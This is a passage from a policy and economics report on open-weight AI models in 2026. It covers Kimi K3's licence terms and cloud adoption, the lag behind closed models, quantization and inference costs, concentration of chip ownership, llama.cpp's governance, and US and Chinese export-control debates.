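| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Separate agreement above $20 million a year, plus rules on acceptable use |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Security review above $10 billion |

Zhipu tightened its terms between June and August, as Moonshot had done between K2 and K3. Google loosened its terms for Gemma 4, dropping the provisions in earlier Gemma licences that let it restrict a user's access remotely. Lambert observes that developers have mostly failed to enforce branding rules. A revenue share may be easier to enforce, because the large clouds are few and visible and have a lot to lose in a lawsuit.

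A developer cannot change the terms of a model it has already released under the MIT or Apache licence, so hosts can keep running GLM-5.2 whatever Zhipu decides about later versions. But they may lose free access to the newest model, which customers tend to want.

The licence probably slowed K3's arrival at Amazon, but it is unclear by how much. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, on 27 January (Mehta, *China’s Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5*, 2026), and Bedrock offered it two weeks later (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). K3 took eight weeks. However, according to the *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), Bedrock's catalogue on 12 August also lacked the latest models from four other families, including GLM-5.2, which had been out since June and needed no agreement. So Amazon was slow that summer even where the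 licence was no obstacle.

### Why hosts could start within days

The accelerators that ran K3 on 27 July had been running other models the day before, whereas a vaccine plant is built around a type of product and takes at least weeks to refit for another. A host with a 10-gigabit connection could download K3's files in about 21 minutes and did not need a regulator to inspect the result.

Hosts did need expertise to run K3, because its design was unusual. Most of its layers replace the usual way of looking back over earlier text with a more efficient method that keeps a fixed-size summary. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that this design broke assumptions in almost every part of the model-serving software. Engineers at SGLang, Moonshot and Nvidia solved these problems together before the release.

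This was technology transfer, like Pfizer's work with Thermo Fisher, and some of it must have happened in private before 27 July. Moonshot wrote on 16 July that it was already working with hosts and open-source software maintainers. The same-day launches therefore make adoption look faster than it was. Even so, the known preparation lasted at least 11 days, while a typical transfer of a vaccine-filling process takes about 18 months.

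The bigger difference is that the engineers had to do the work only once, because their solution was a program that every other host could copy along with the weights. Pfizer's team would have had to start almost from scratch with a second contractor.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks much of the commercial point of releasing weights is to make use of other companies' compute. "You basically unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in," he told Scientific American for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a few days before K3's weights came out. US export controls limit the chips that Moonshot can buy. Once the weights were public, American companies could serve K3 on chips that Moonshot could not have imported. Amazon now does this and pays Moonshot for it. Chan also predicted that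 platforms such as Databricks would offer the model, and Databricks has since done so.

The subscription pause supports Chan's argument, since Moonshot had more customers than it could serve. But the chips that hosts gave to K3 were "extra" only for K3. They were already in use, so in the short run the release moved compute from other models to K3 without changing the total. Customers presumably gained from the switch, or they would not have made it.

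A university with one server of older chips still could not run K3 on its own hardware. For such users, the release mattered mainly because they could choose among several hosts.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap to closed models

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so it again had the model to itself for less than two weeks. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It still has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active, so it needs the same hardware as K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for the model on two Huawei systems, which gives Chinese hosts an alternative to Nvidia.

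Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the best closed models than K3 had. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites its score of 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a different Artificial Analysis index, one designed for comparing models over several years. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out. The lag at release had been 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

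The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Raschka's method probably understates how far open-weight models trail the laboratories, which may have had private models with these scores earlier.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cited an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. At Mozilla's estimated lag, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. For shorter tasks, the difference may not matter. Cloutier and colleagues judge that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's models so profitable. They also warn against measuring progress over several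 years with a single set of tests, because every test suits the models of its time.

The lag may depend partly on the closed models. US officials have accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable to help create K3, and the company denies that K3's performance comes from copying another model's answers. If the officials are right, closed laboratories could lengthen the lag by better protecting their models' output.

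Whether the gap is closing depends on the test. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) found in June that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since mid-2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. Dborin, whose company sells inference, did not believe the forecast. Across 18 tests, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout, and much of the apparent catching up came from coding. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro had 337.

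## What a user with little hardware gets

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro need more memory than a server with eight H100s has, so most small organisations cannot run the best open-weight models on their own machines. They can run smaller models, which score lower on tests. A small machine also has less computing time to spend on each problem, and the same model often does better with more computing time.

### What fits on one graphics card

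The memory that a model's weights take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, has about 33 billion weights. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that Epoch AI priced at under $2,500, has 32 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for new releases, the model's weights take up 66 GB, about twice what the card holds. At eight bits they take up 33 GB and leave no room for anything else. At four bits, with the same kind of scaling factors as Kimi K3, they take up 17.5 GB. That leaves about 14 GB for the text the model is working on, enough for roughly 55,000 tokens at a quarter of a megabyte each, which is typical of a model this size.

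The table repeats the calculation for other models on Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI, August 2025) | 22 billion | 44 GB | 22 GB | 11.7 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, March 2025) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14.3 GB |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (Alibaba, July 2025) | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 16.5 GB |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 17.5 GB |

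Some newer releases suit even smaller machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, included small models with official low-precision versions, and that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run such versions on ordinary computers. Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone, and the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes that it matches GPT-4o, one of the best closed models of 2024. His chart uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence about longer work.

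One server can hold far larger models. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which would fit about 1.2 trillion weights at 4.25 bits each if the text being processed took up no space. DeepSeek V3 would take up about 370 GB.

### How quantization works and what it costs

Quantization means storing weights at lower precision. A program divides the weights into small groups, finds the range of values in each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. Four bits allow 16 levels, and two bits allow four. If the weights in a group run from −0.08 to 0.08, the 16 levels are about 0.011 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.005. With four levels, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.027, a third of the largest value in the group.

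Small rounding errors partly cancel out because the model adds up thousands of products at each step. Eight-bit versions usually perform almost as well as the originals, and good four-bit versions lose a little quality. Quality tends to drop quickly below about three bits. Developers can reduce the loss by training the model with the rounding already in place.

For a user short of memory, the loss of quality at four bits is usually worth accepting. The 17.5 GB that holds Qwen3 32B at four bits would hold a model of only about 9 billion weights at 16 bits, and the larger model is normally better. Quantization also makes the model faster, because the GPU has fewer bytes to read for each token. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 trillion bytes a second, so it can read the four-bit weights about 100 times a second and generate up to 100 tokens a second for a single user.

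### How far behind small models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on an RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, close to the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored on its release nearly eight months earlier. GPT-5, released eight days after the Qwen model, scored 69. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

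In September 2026, Mozilla published a more recent comparison that measured the gap in points rather than months. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the closed leader. Someone with one GPU therefore loses much more by lacking hardware than by lacking access to closed models.

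For everyday questions, the loss is smaller. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that run on local machines with a frontier model in the cloud. Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, reports that the best local model did at least as well on 71.3% of chat and reasoning queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. His 89% figure for 2026 is an upper limit for a system that picks a suitable local model for each query, and a single model would do worse.

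Hardware is only one obstacle for users. In a survey of 1,411 developers reported by Mozilla, 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge in using open models, 24% named maintenance, 23% named the complexity of deployment, and 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

### How more inference improves the same weights

With more compute, a model can do more using the same weights. It can write out longer reasoning before it answers, which lets it break a problem into steps and catch some of its own mistakes. It can attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Several copies can also work as agents, each using tools on part of a job, while another copy combines their results.

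More computation at inference can raise a model's score substantially. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which takes the figures from OpenAI's chart. Small open models gain too. s1-32B, released in January 2025, fits on one graphics card when compressed to four bits per weight. Its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, when its developers made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

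But each further gain tends to take more compute. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with a limited budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI governance at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that a person would probably solve such a puzzle for less than $5. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, o1-mini scored 60% normally and 62% when set to reason harder, according to Epoch AI's data.

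Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects more inference compute to help most on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. He cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference can help as much as a three- to tenfold increase in compute for the main training run. The gains often stop after inference grows by a few orders of magnitude, and getting past that point takes new research.

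### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with 100. The company in the earlier example had 100 times the hospital's budget. If the hospital could afford one attempt, the company could afford 100, so with the same weights the hospital would have a 2% chance of solving the problem and the company an 87% chance.

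Real attempts are rarely independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts solve only 49% of the problems, and more attempts can never solve more than half. Brown and colleagues at Stanford saw a similar pattern in 2024 when they gave an open-weight DeepSeek model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them.

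A poor checker does even more damage. If it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right on 2% of attempts, only 29% of accepted answers are correct, and extra attempts do not improve that share. Medical opinions are harder to check than mathematical proofs or programs with thorough tests.

Models may also learn little from failed attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the results suggest they struggle to learn from experience.

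Repeated short attempts suit a small machine much better than long jobs do. A chip that would otherwise be idle while it waits for data from memory can make ten attempts at once in little more time than one. The RTX 5090 running Qwen3 32B has enough memory for ten simultaneous attempts of about 5,500 tokens each, and could finish 100 in roughly ten minutes. But an agent working on a large program may need to keep hundreds of thousands of tokens in memory, which is more than the card can hold even for one attempt.

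Companies with data centres can run far more agents than a user with little hardware. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could support about 30–170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model. Cheap open weights would thus multiply the number of agents, but mostly for whoever controls the chips.

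### Ord's argument about open weights

Ord concludes that if progress comes mainly from using more inference, open-weight models will matter somewhat less, for both good and ill. He imagines that training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 and that developers then improve results by using 100 times as much inference. Running the model would account for most of the cost, so free weights would save users relatively little. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same running costs. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), made the same claim without the word "somewhat".

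Ord makes an exception for people who need very good results on only a few tasks. They can spend heavily on each task, so more inference brings more models up to the level they need, which could increase some kinds of misuse. Most users have many tasks, and the richer users among them would get better results. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the model versions that used the most inference.

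Ord acknowledges that the scenario is a simplification. Training has not stalled. Models have moved well past GPT-5, and Kimi K3 is far larger than earlier open-weight models, so the choice of weights still makes a big difference. Part of his argument also favours wider access, because training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips working closely together, while inference can be spread over many sites. More companies could therefore compete to supply inference, especially if the weights are free.

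### How fast inference is getting cheaper

The use of inference is growing, but its price is falling rapidly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, this cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

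Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) instead estimate how list prices per token changed across the market for models of equal capability. Mozilla tracks the price of the cheapest model at about GPT-4's level, which fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months.

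| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a fixed score | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at fixed capability, weighted by use | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Mozilla | Lowest price per token at GPT-4's level | About 3-fold (66%) |
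| Zhu | Price per token at fixed capability | 1.7-fold (40%) |

Part of the difference is that a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The total cost fell about threefold, but an index of token prices would have shown a rise because each token had become almost three times as expensive.

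The periods differ too, and the fall has been uneven. Zhu finds no decline between January and July 2026, and half of the total change since January 2025 came in two months when new models appeared, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. However, Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, too few to contradict Roodman's result.

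Prices for existing models barely move, so a user has to keep changing models to benefit. Changing models is easier for someone who rents than for someone whose graphics card limits which models they can run.

### Whether falling prices close the gap

Epoch AI cites these price falls in response to Ord's related argument that high inference costs would be a lasting burden. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, and costs fall tenfold a year, the task will cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the decline could slow, because very small models may never become good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle.

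Suppose prices fall tenfold for everyone. A small user who could afford ten attempts at a problem can now afford 100, and a rich user who could afford 100 can now afford 1,000. The table gives their chances of success on the problem from the earlier example and on one ten times as hard.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
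| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The gap between the two users shrinks from 69 points to 13 on the easier problem but grows from 16 to 68 on the harder one. Falling prices therefore close the gap on any given task but open one on harder tasks. A clinic that summarises patient notes needs a fixed level of ability, so once a cheap model reaches it, the clinic loses nothing if a hospital chain can afford more. But a small company that competes with larger ones to discover drugs or write software may stay just as far behind.

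Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models, even as each level of performance became cheaper to reach.

Closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, can also provide cheap inference. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that as closed models get cheaper, open models become less of a threat to the companies selling closed ones. For a user without hardware, the cheapest adequate service may well be a closed one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that cheap access through a foreign company's service replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on the platform. The provider can also raise its prices. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Its customers had to pay more or find another host, but the increase did not affect people running a downloaded model on their own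 machines.

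## Who hosts open models, who earns from them and who can cut them off

When DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, its customers could switch to another host of the same model, which customers of a closed model can't do. But hosts buy or rent their chips from a small group of companies, and governments can put pressure on all of them.

### Who makes and owns the chips

Nvidia earns 80–90% of the revenue from AI accelerators, AMD about 7% and Intel 1.5%, according to market figures cited in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026). Revenue figures largely exclude chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

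Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, three-quarters of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch AI's data on where the chips are located is older and covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in the GPU clusters it knew of was in the United States and 15% was in China.

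According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. Google's share includes chips that it rents to cloud customers, some of whom run open models. The ownership figures therefore show who can set the terms for using a chip, but give little information about whose models it runs.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

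HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many small firms. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. The table compares concentration in chips with concentration in open-model downloads, using the download shares in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Some entries are ranges or limits because the published shares cover only the largest firms.

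| | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator revenue | Nvidia, 80–90% | 0.64–0.82 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, about 25% | At least 0.115 | Fewer than 9 |
| Downloads of new open models | LM Studio community, 16.4% | 0.046–0.057 | 18–22 |

The download figure probably understates how concentrated downloads are among model makers. The LM Studio community repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, and crediting those downloads to DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other original developers would leave fewer developers with larger shares. Even so, users have far more choice of open models than of chips to run them on.

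### How much people use open models

No one has a complete count of open model use. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Among models created in the final year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Individuals with no known affiliation had 33.8%, and international online groups had 23.8%.

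Downloads are a rough guide to use because a host can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a hobbyist can download one and never open it. Automatic downloads also inflate the counts. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, test it with software that downloads a small, outdated model on every run. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old from their main comparisons.

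OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different hosts, counts tokens and requests instead. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by tokens were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. These figures exclude use outside OpenRouter, such as a company buying Claude directly from Anthropic or a hospital running Qwen on its own server. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a gauge because its users are a limited group and its traffic leans towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

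Surveys reach people who run their own models. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But a developer who tries an open model once a month counts as much as one whose product depends on it.

The same survey found that open models reached production, meaning use in a working product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed models. Mozilla blames poor tools rather than weak models or small budgets. Larger companies were no better at getting open models into production. People who had given up on open models complained about cost about as much as those still using them, and the main difference was that they reported more trouble with day-to-day operation. But cost was the most common complaint overall, so a small budget may still stop people from starting. Mozilla campaigns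 for open AI, which makes its finding that open models lag more credible than its explanation.

### Share of use and share of revenue

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), used OpenRouter data to compare use with prices. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and cost on average six times as much as open ones. If *u* is open models' share of tokens and *k* is their price as a fraction of the closed price, their share of revenue is

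revenue share = *u* × *k* / ( *u* × *k* + 1 − *u* )

If open models account for 20% of use (*u*) and their price is one-sixth that of closed models (*k*), they earn about 4% of the revenue. The price gap is narrower among the newest models, where Mozilla puts the best open model's price at 60% of the closed leader's. The table shows how open models' share of revenue would change with their price and use.

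| Open models' share of tokens | Revenue share at one-sixth of the closed price | Revenue share at 60% of the closed price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 50% | 14% | 38% |
| 80% | 40% | 71% |

Low revenue is partly good news, because users are paying less. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good. Customers mostly did not switch, perhaps because of the operational problems Mozilla describes or because they trusted a familiar supplier more.

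The developer of an open model receives only part of this revenue, and sometimes none. A host can serve GLM-5.2 without paying Zhipu. Moonshot reportedly asked the big clouds for a 30% share. At that rate, if open models earn 4% of the market's revenue, developers get 1.2% of the market's revenue and hosts keep 2.8%. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists other sources of income, such as adapting models for particular customers, but reports that investors have invested far less in open-model companies than in OpenAI and Anthropic.

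### Does control stay with the owners of compute?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known argument that openness does little to redistribute power. They accept that open models let people inspect, reuse and adapt AI. But training a competing model or serving one to millions of people also takes compute, data and labour, which a few large companies control. Those companies can earn money from an open model, whoever made it, by renting out the machines that run it. They can also use outsiders' improvements in their own products and cite openness when arguing against regulation. Foster connects this argument to "open washing", the charge that a company claims the social benefits of open source without meeting its standards.

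Kimi K3 gives the argument some support. Moonshot could not serve all its customers, so American clouds now run the model and keep part of the revenue. But when the argument appeared, the leading open-weight models came mainly from Meta, one of the largest owners of compute. Since then, Moonshot and DeepSeek have trained models close to the frontier without owning a global cloud business. The ability to train a strong model has therefore spread further than the argument implied, and much further than the ability to serve one to everyone.

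Defenders of openness reply that hosts have to compete. Lee and colleagues report Nagle's finding that open models encourage competition among cloud providers, and they accept that openness can lower the cost of inference. Any host with enough chips can offer the same weights, so no host can charge much more than its rivals for long. Customers can also switch hosts without rewriting their software or testing a new model. Foster adds that even partly open models reduce costs and help firms build skills, and may help some firms catch up with the leaders.

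These replies answer part of the argument. Competition limits a host's profit on a model but has less effect on what Nvidia charges for chips, because all the hosts are bidding for them. Customers may also come to depend on the products sold around the weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese open models with Huawei's strategy in telecoms and warns that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell these products. A government that builds its services on Alibaba's cloud could move Qwen to another host in a day but might need years to replace the other Alibaba products it uses.

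### Whether running models locally escapes control

People who run a model on their own machine do not need a host. Many of them use llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors. Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. Lee and colleagues studied the 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted over the next three years, classifying each by the part of the program it altered and by its author's employer. Widder co-wrote this study and also helped make the argument about compute, so the study is not an independent test of that argument.

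The program has widened access. By March 2026 it supported 104 model families and 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, AMD, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm. Versions for Nvidia hardware made up about a quarter of downloads, and versions for Apple hardware about 9%. Apple, Huawei and Qualcomm have little or no share of the cloud market that Nvidia dominates.

But companies have gained influence over the program's development. Volunteers and other individual contributors made about 65% of accepted changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026. The core team and others maintained the program's code for CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and Nvidia wrote few of the changes to it. Nvidia contributed more to the code for Vulkan, a shared standard intended to work on any maker's graphics chips, and by 2026 was writing about half of the changes to that code. One of Nvidia's Vulkan changes added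 a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware.

Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the companies that make the models wrote only 6.7% of the changes supporting them, and the typical company wrote none. Most of the rest came from the core team and from contributors whose employers are unknown. Support for a new model with an unusual design may therefore have to wait until someone else has time to add it.

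In February 2026 Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face, and llama.cpp kept its open licence. Hugging Face now runs the main download site, helps convert models into llama.cpp's format, and employs the people who decide which changes to accept. Lee and colleagues conclude that local inference has moved control to chip makers, distributors and maintainers. Hugging Face has some protection against control by any one company, because its investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid a dominant shareholder.

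Accepted changes show who does the work, but the study treats them as a weak guide to adoption or strategic importance. Hugging Face cannot switch off a copy of llama.cpp already on someone's laptop, and if it neglected the project, other programmers could legally start their own version. That would be difficult without the core team, but cloud customers don't have that option. The evidence suggests that local users still depend on others for new models and devices, but that nobody can easily stop them from running what they already have.

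### Where governments can intervene

Governments can first intervene when chips are sold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). It later relaxed some of the limits, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for a 25% fee. Leading Chinese AI founders say the shortage of compute leaves China about two years behind, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, but the founders were probably judging computing capacity rather than test scores.

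The restrictions, which were intended to slow Chinese AI, have also encouraged Chinese laboratories to publish weights. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly makes up for China's shortage of compute and gives Chinese chip makers a common model to design for. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that China cannot afford enough compute to run AI for the rest of the world, and that open weights pass this cost to the countries that use them.

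A government can also order a company to stop serving foreigners. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models, then reversed the order. Lawfare says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download and run it on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare presents both releases as responses to the order. The order may well have influenced their timing and advertising, but neither organisation could have built a model in a day or two.

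Blacklisting a developer is less effective if its model is free to download. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts what American companies can send to Zhipu but does not stop them from using its models. Even a full ban on doing business with a developer might not cover its published weights. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading them as a transfer of information exempt from the ban, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China.

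Kimi K3's licence requires most hosts to make an agreement with Moonshot, and Interconnected points out that this is clearly a business transaction. Sanctions on Moonshot would make the agreement illegal, and the Commerce Department could also try to block it under a rule on technology deals with "foreign adversary" companies. By asking hosts to pay, Moonshot gave the US government a way to remove K3 from American clouds that it may not have for GLM-5.2.

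The US government could instead forbid companies to host certain foreign models. This would mainly affect the large American clouds, which are easy to identify and inspect. Foreign hosts could keep offering the models, and enforcing a ban against people with private copies would be very difficult. It is also unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

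### The American debate in 2026

Kimi K3's release made these possibilities a political issue. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, more than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter against restrictions. The letter argues that open weights increase competition among developers, clouds and chip makers, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release, but argue that a ban would be the wrong response. They also want the government to provide more compute for start-ups and researchers.

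Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five largest owners of AI compute, signed the letter. So did Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatures fit Widder, Whittaker and West's argument well, because companies that sell chips or rent out machines benefit when models are free. The letter's claims about competition may still be right. Many smaller hosts and software companies also signed, and they would lose business if only a few closed models remained.

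An August 2026 article in Just Security supporting restrictions cites US government tests that found security flaws and weak safeguards in Chinese models. It also accuses Chinese developers of using smuggled chips and copying American models, and argues that their free models are driving out American open-model developers. Brookings replies that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese makers won markets abroad. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to respond by developing safer open models itself.

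According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by the beginning of September. Amazon began offering K3 later that month. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether it could work. So far, the US government has cut off only closed models made by an American company.

### If developers stop releasing weights

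The Chinese government has more power over future releases, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies it can control. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the strictest option was a ban on public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai in which he urged his audience to encourage open source and called for stronger laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

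On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not foreign access through an API, a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simplified licensing process. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft particularly targets the highest-ranked models. The draft would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

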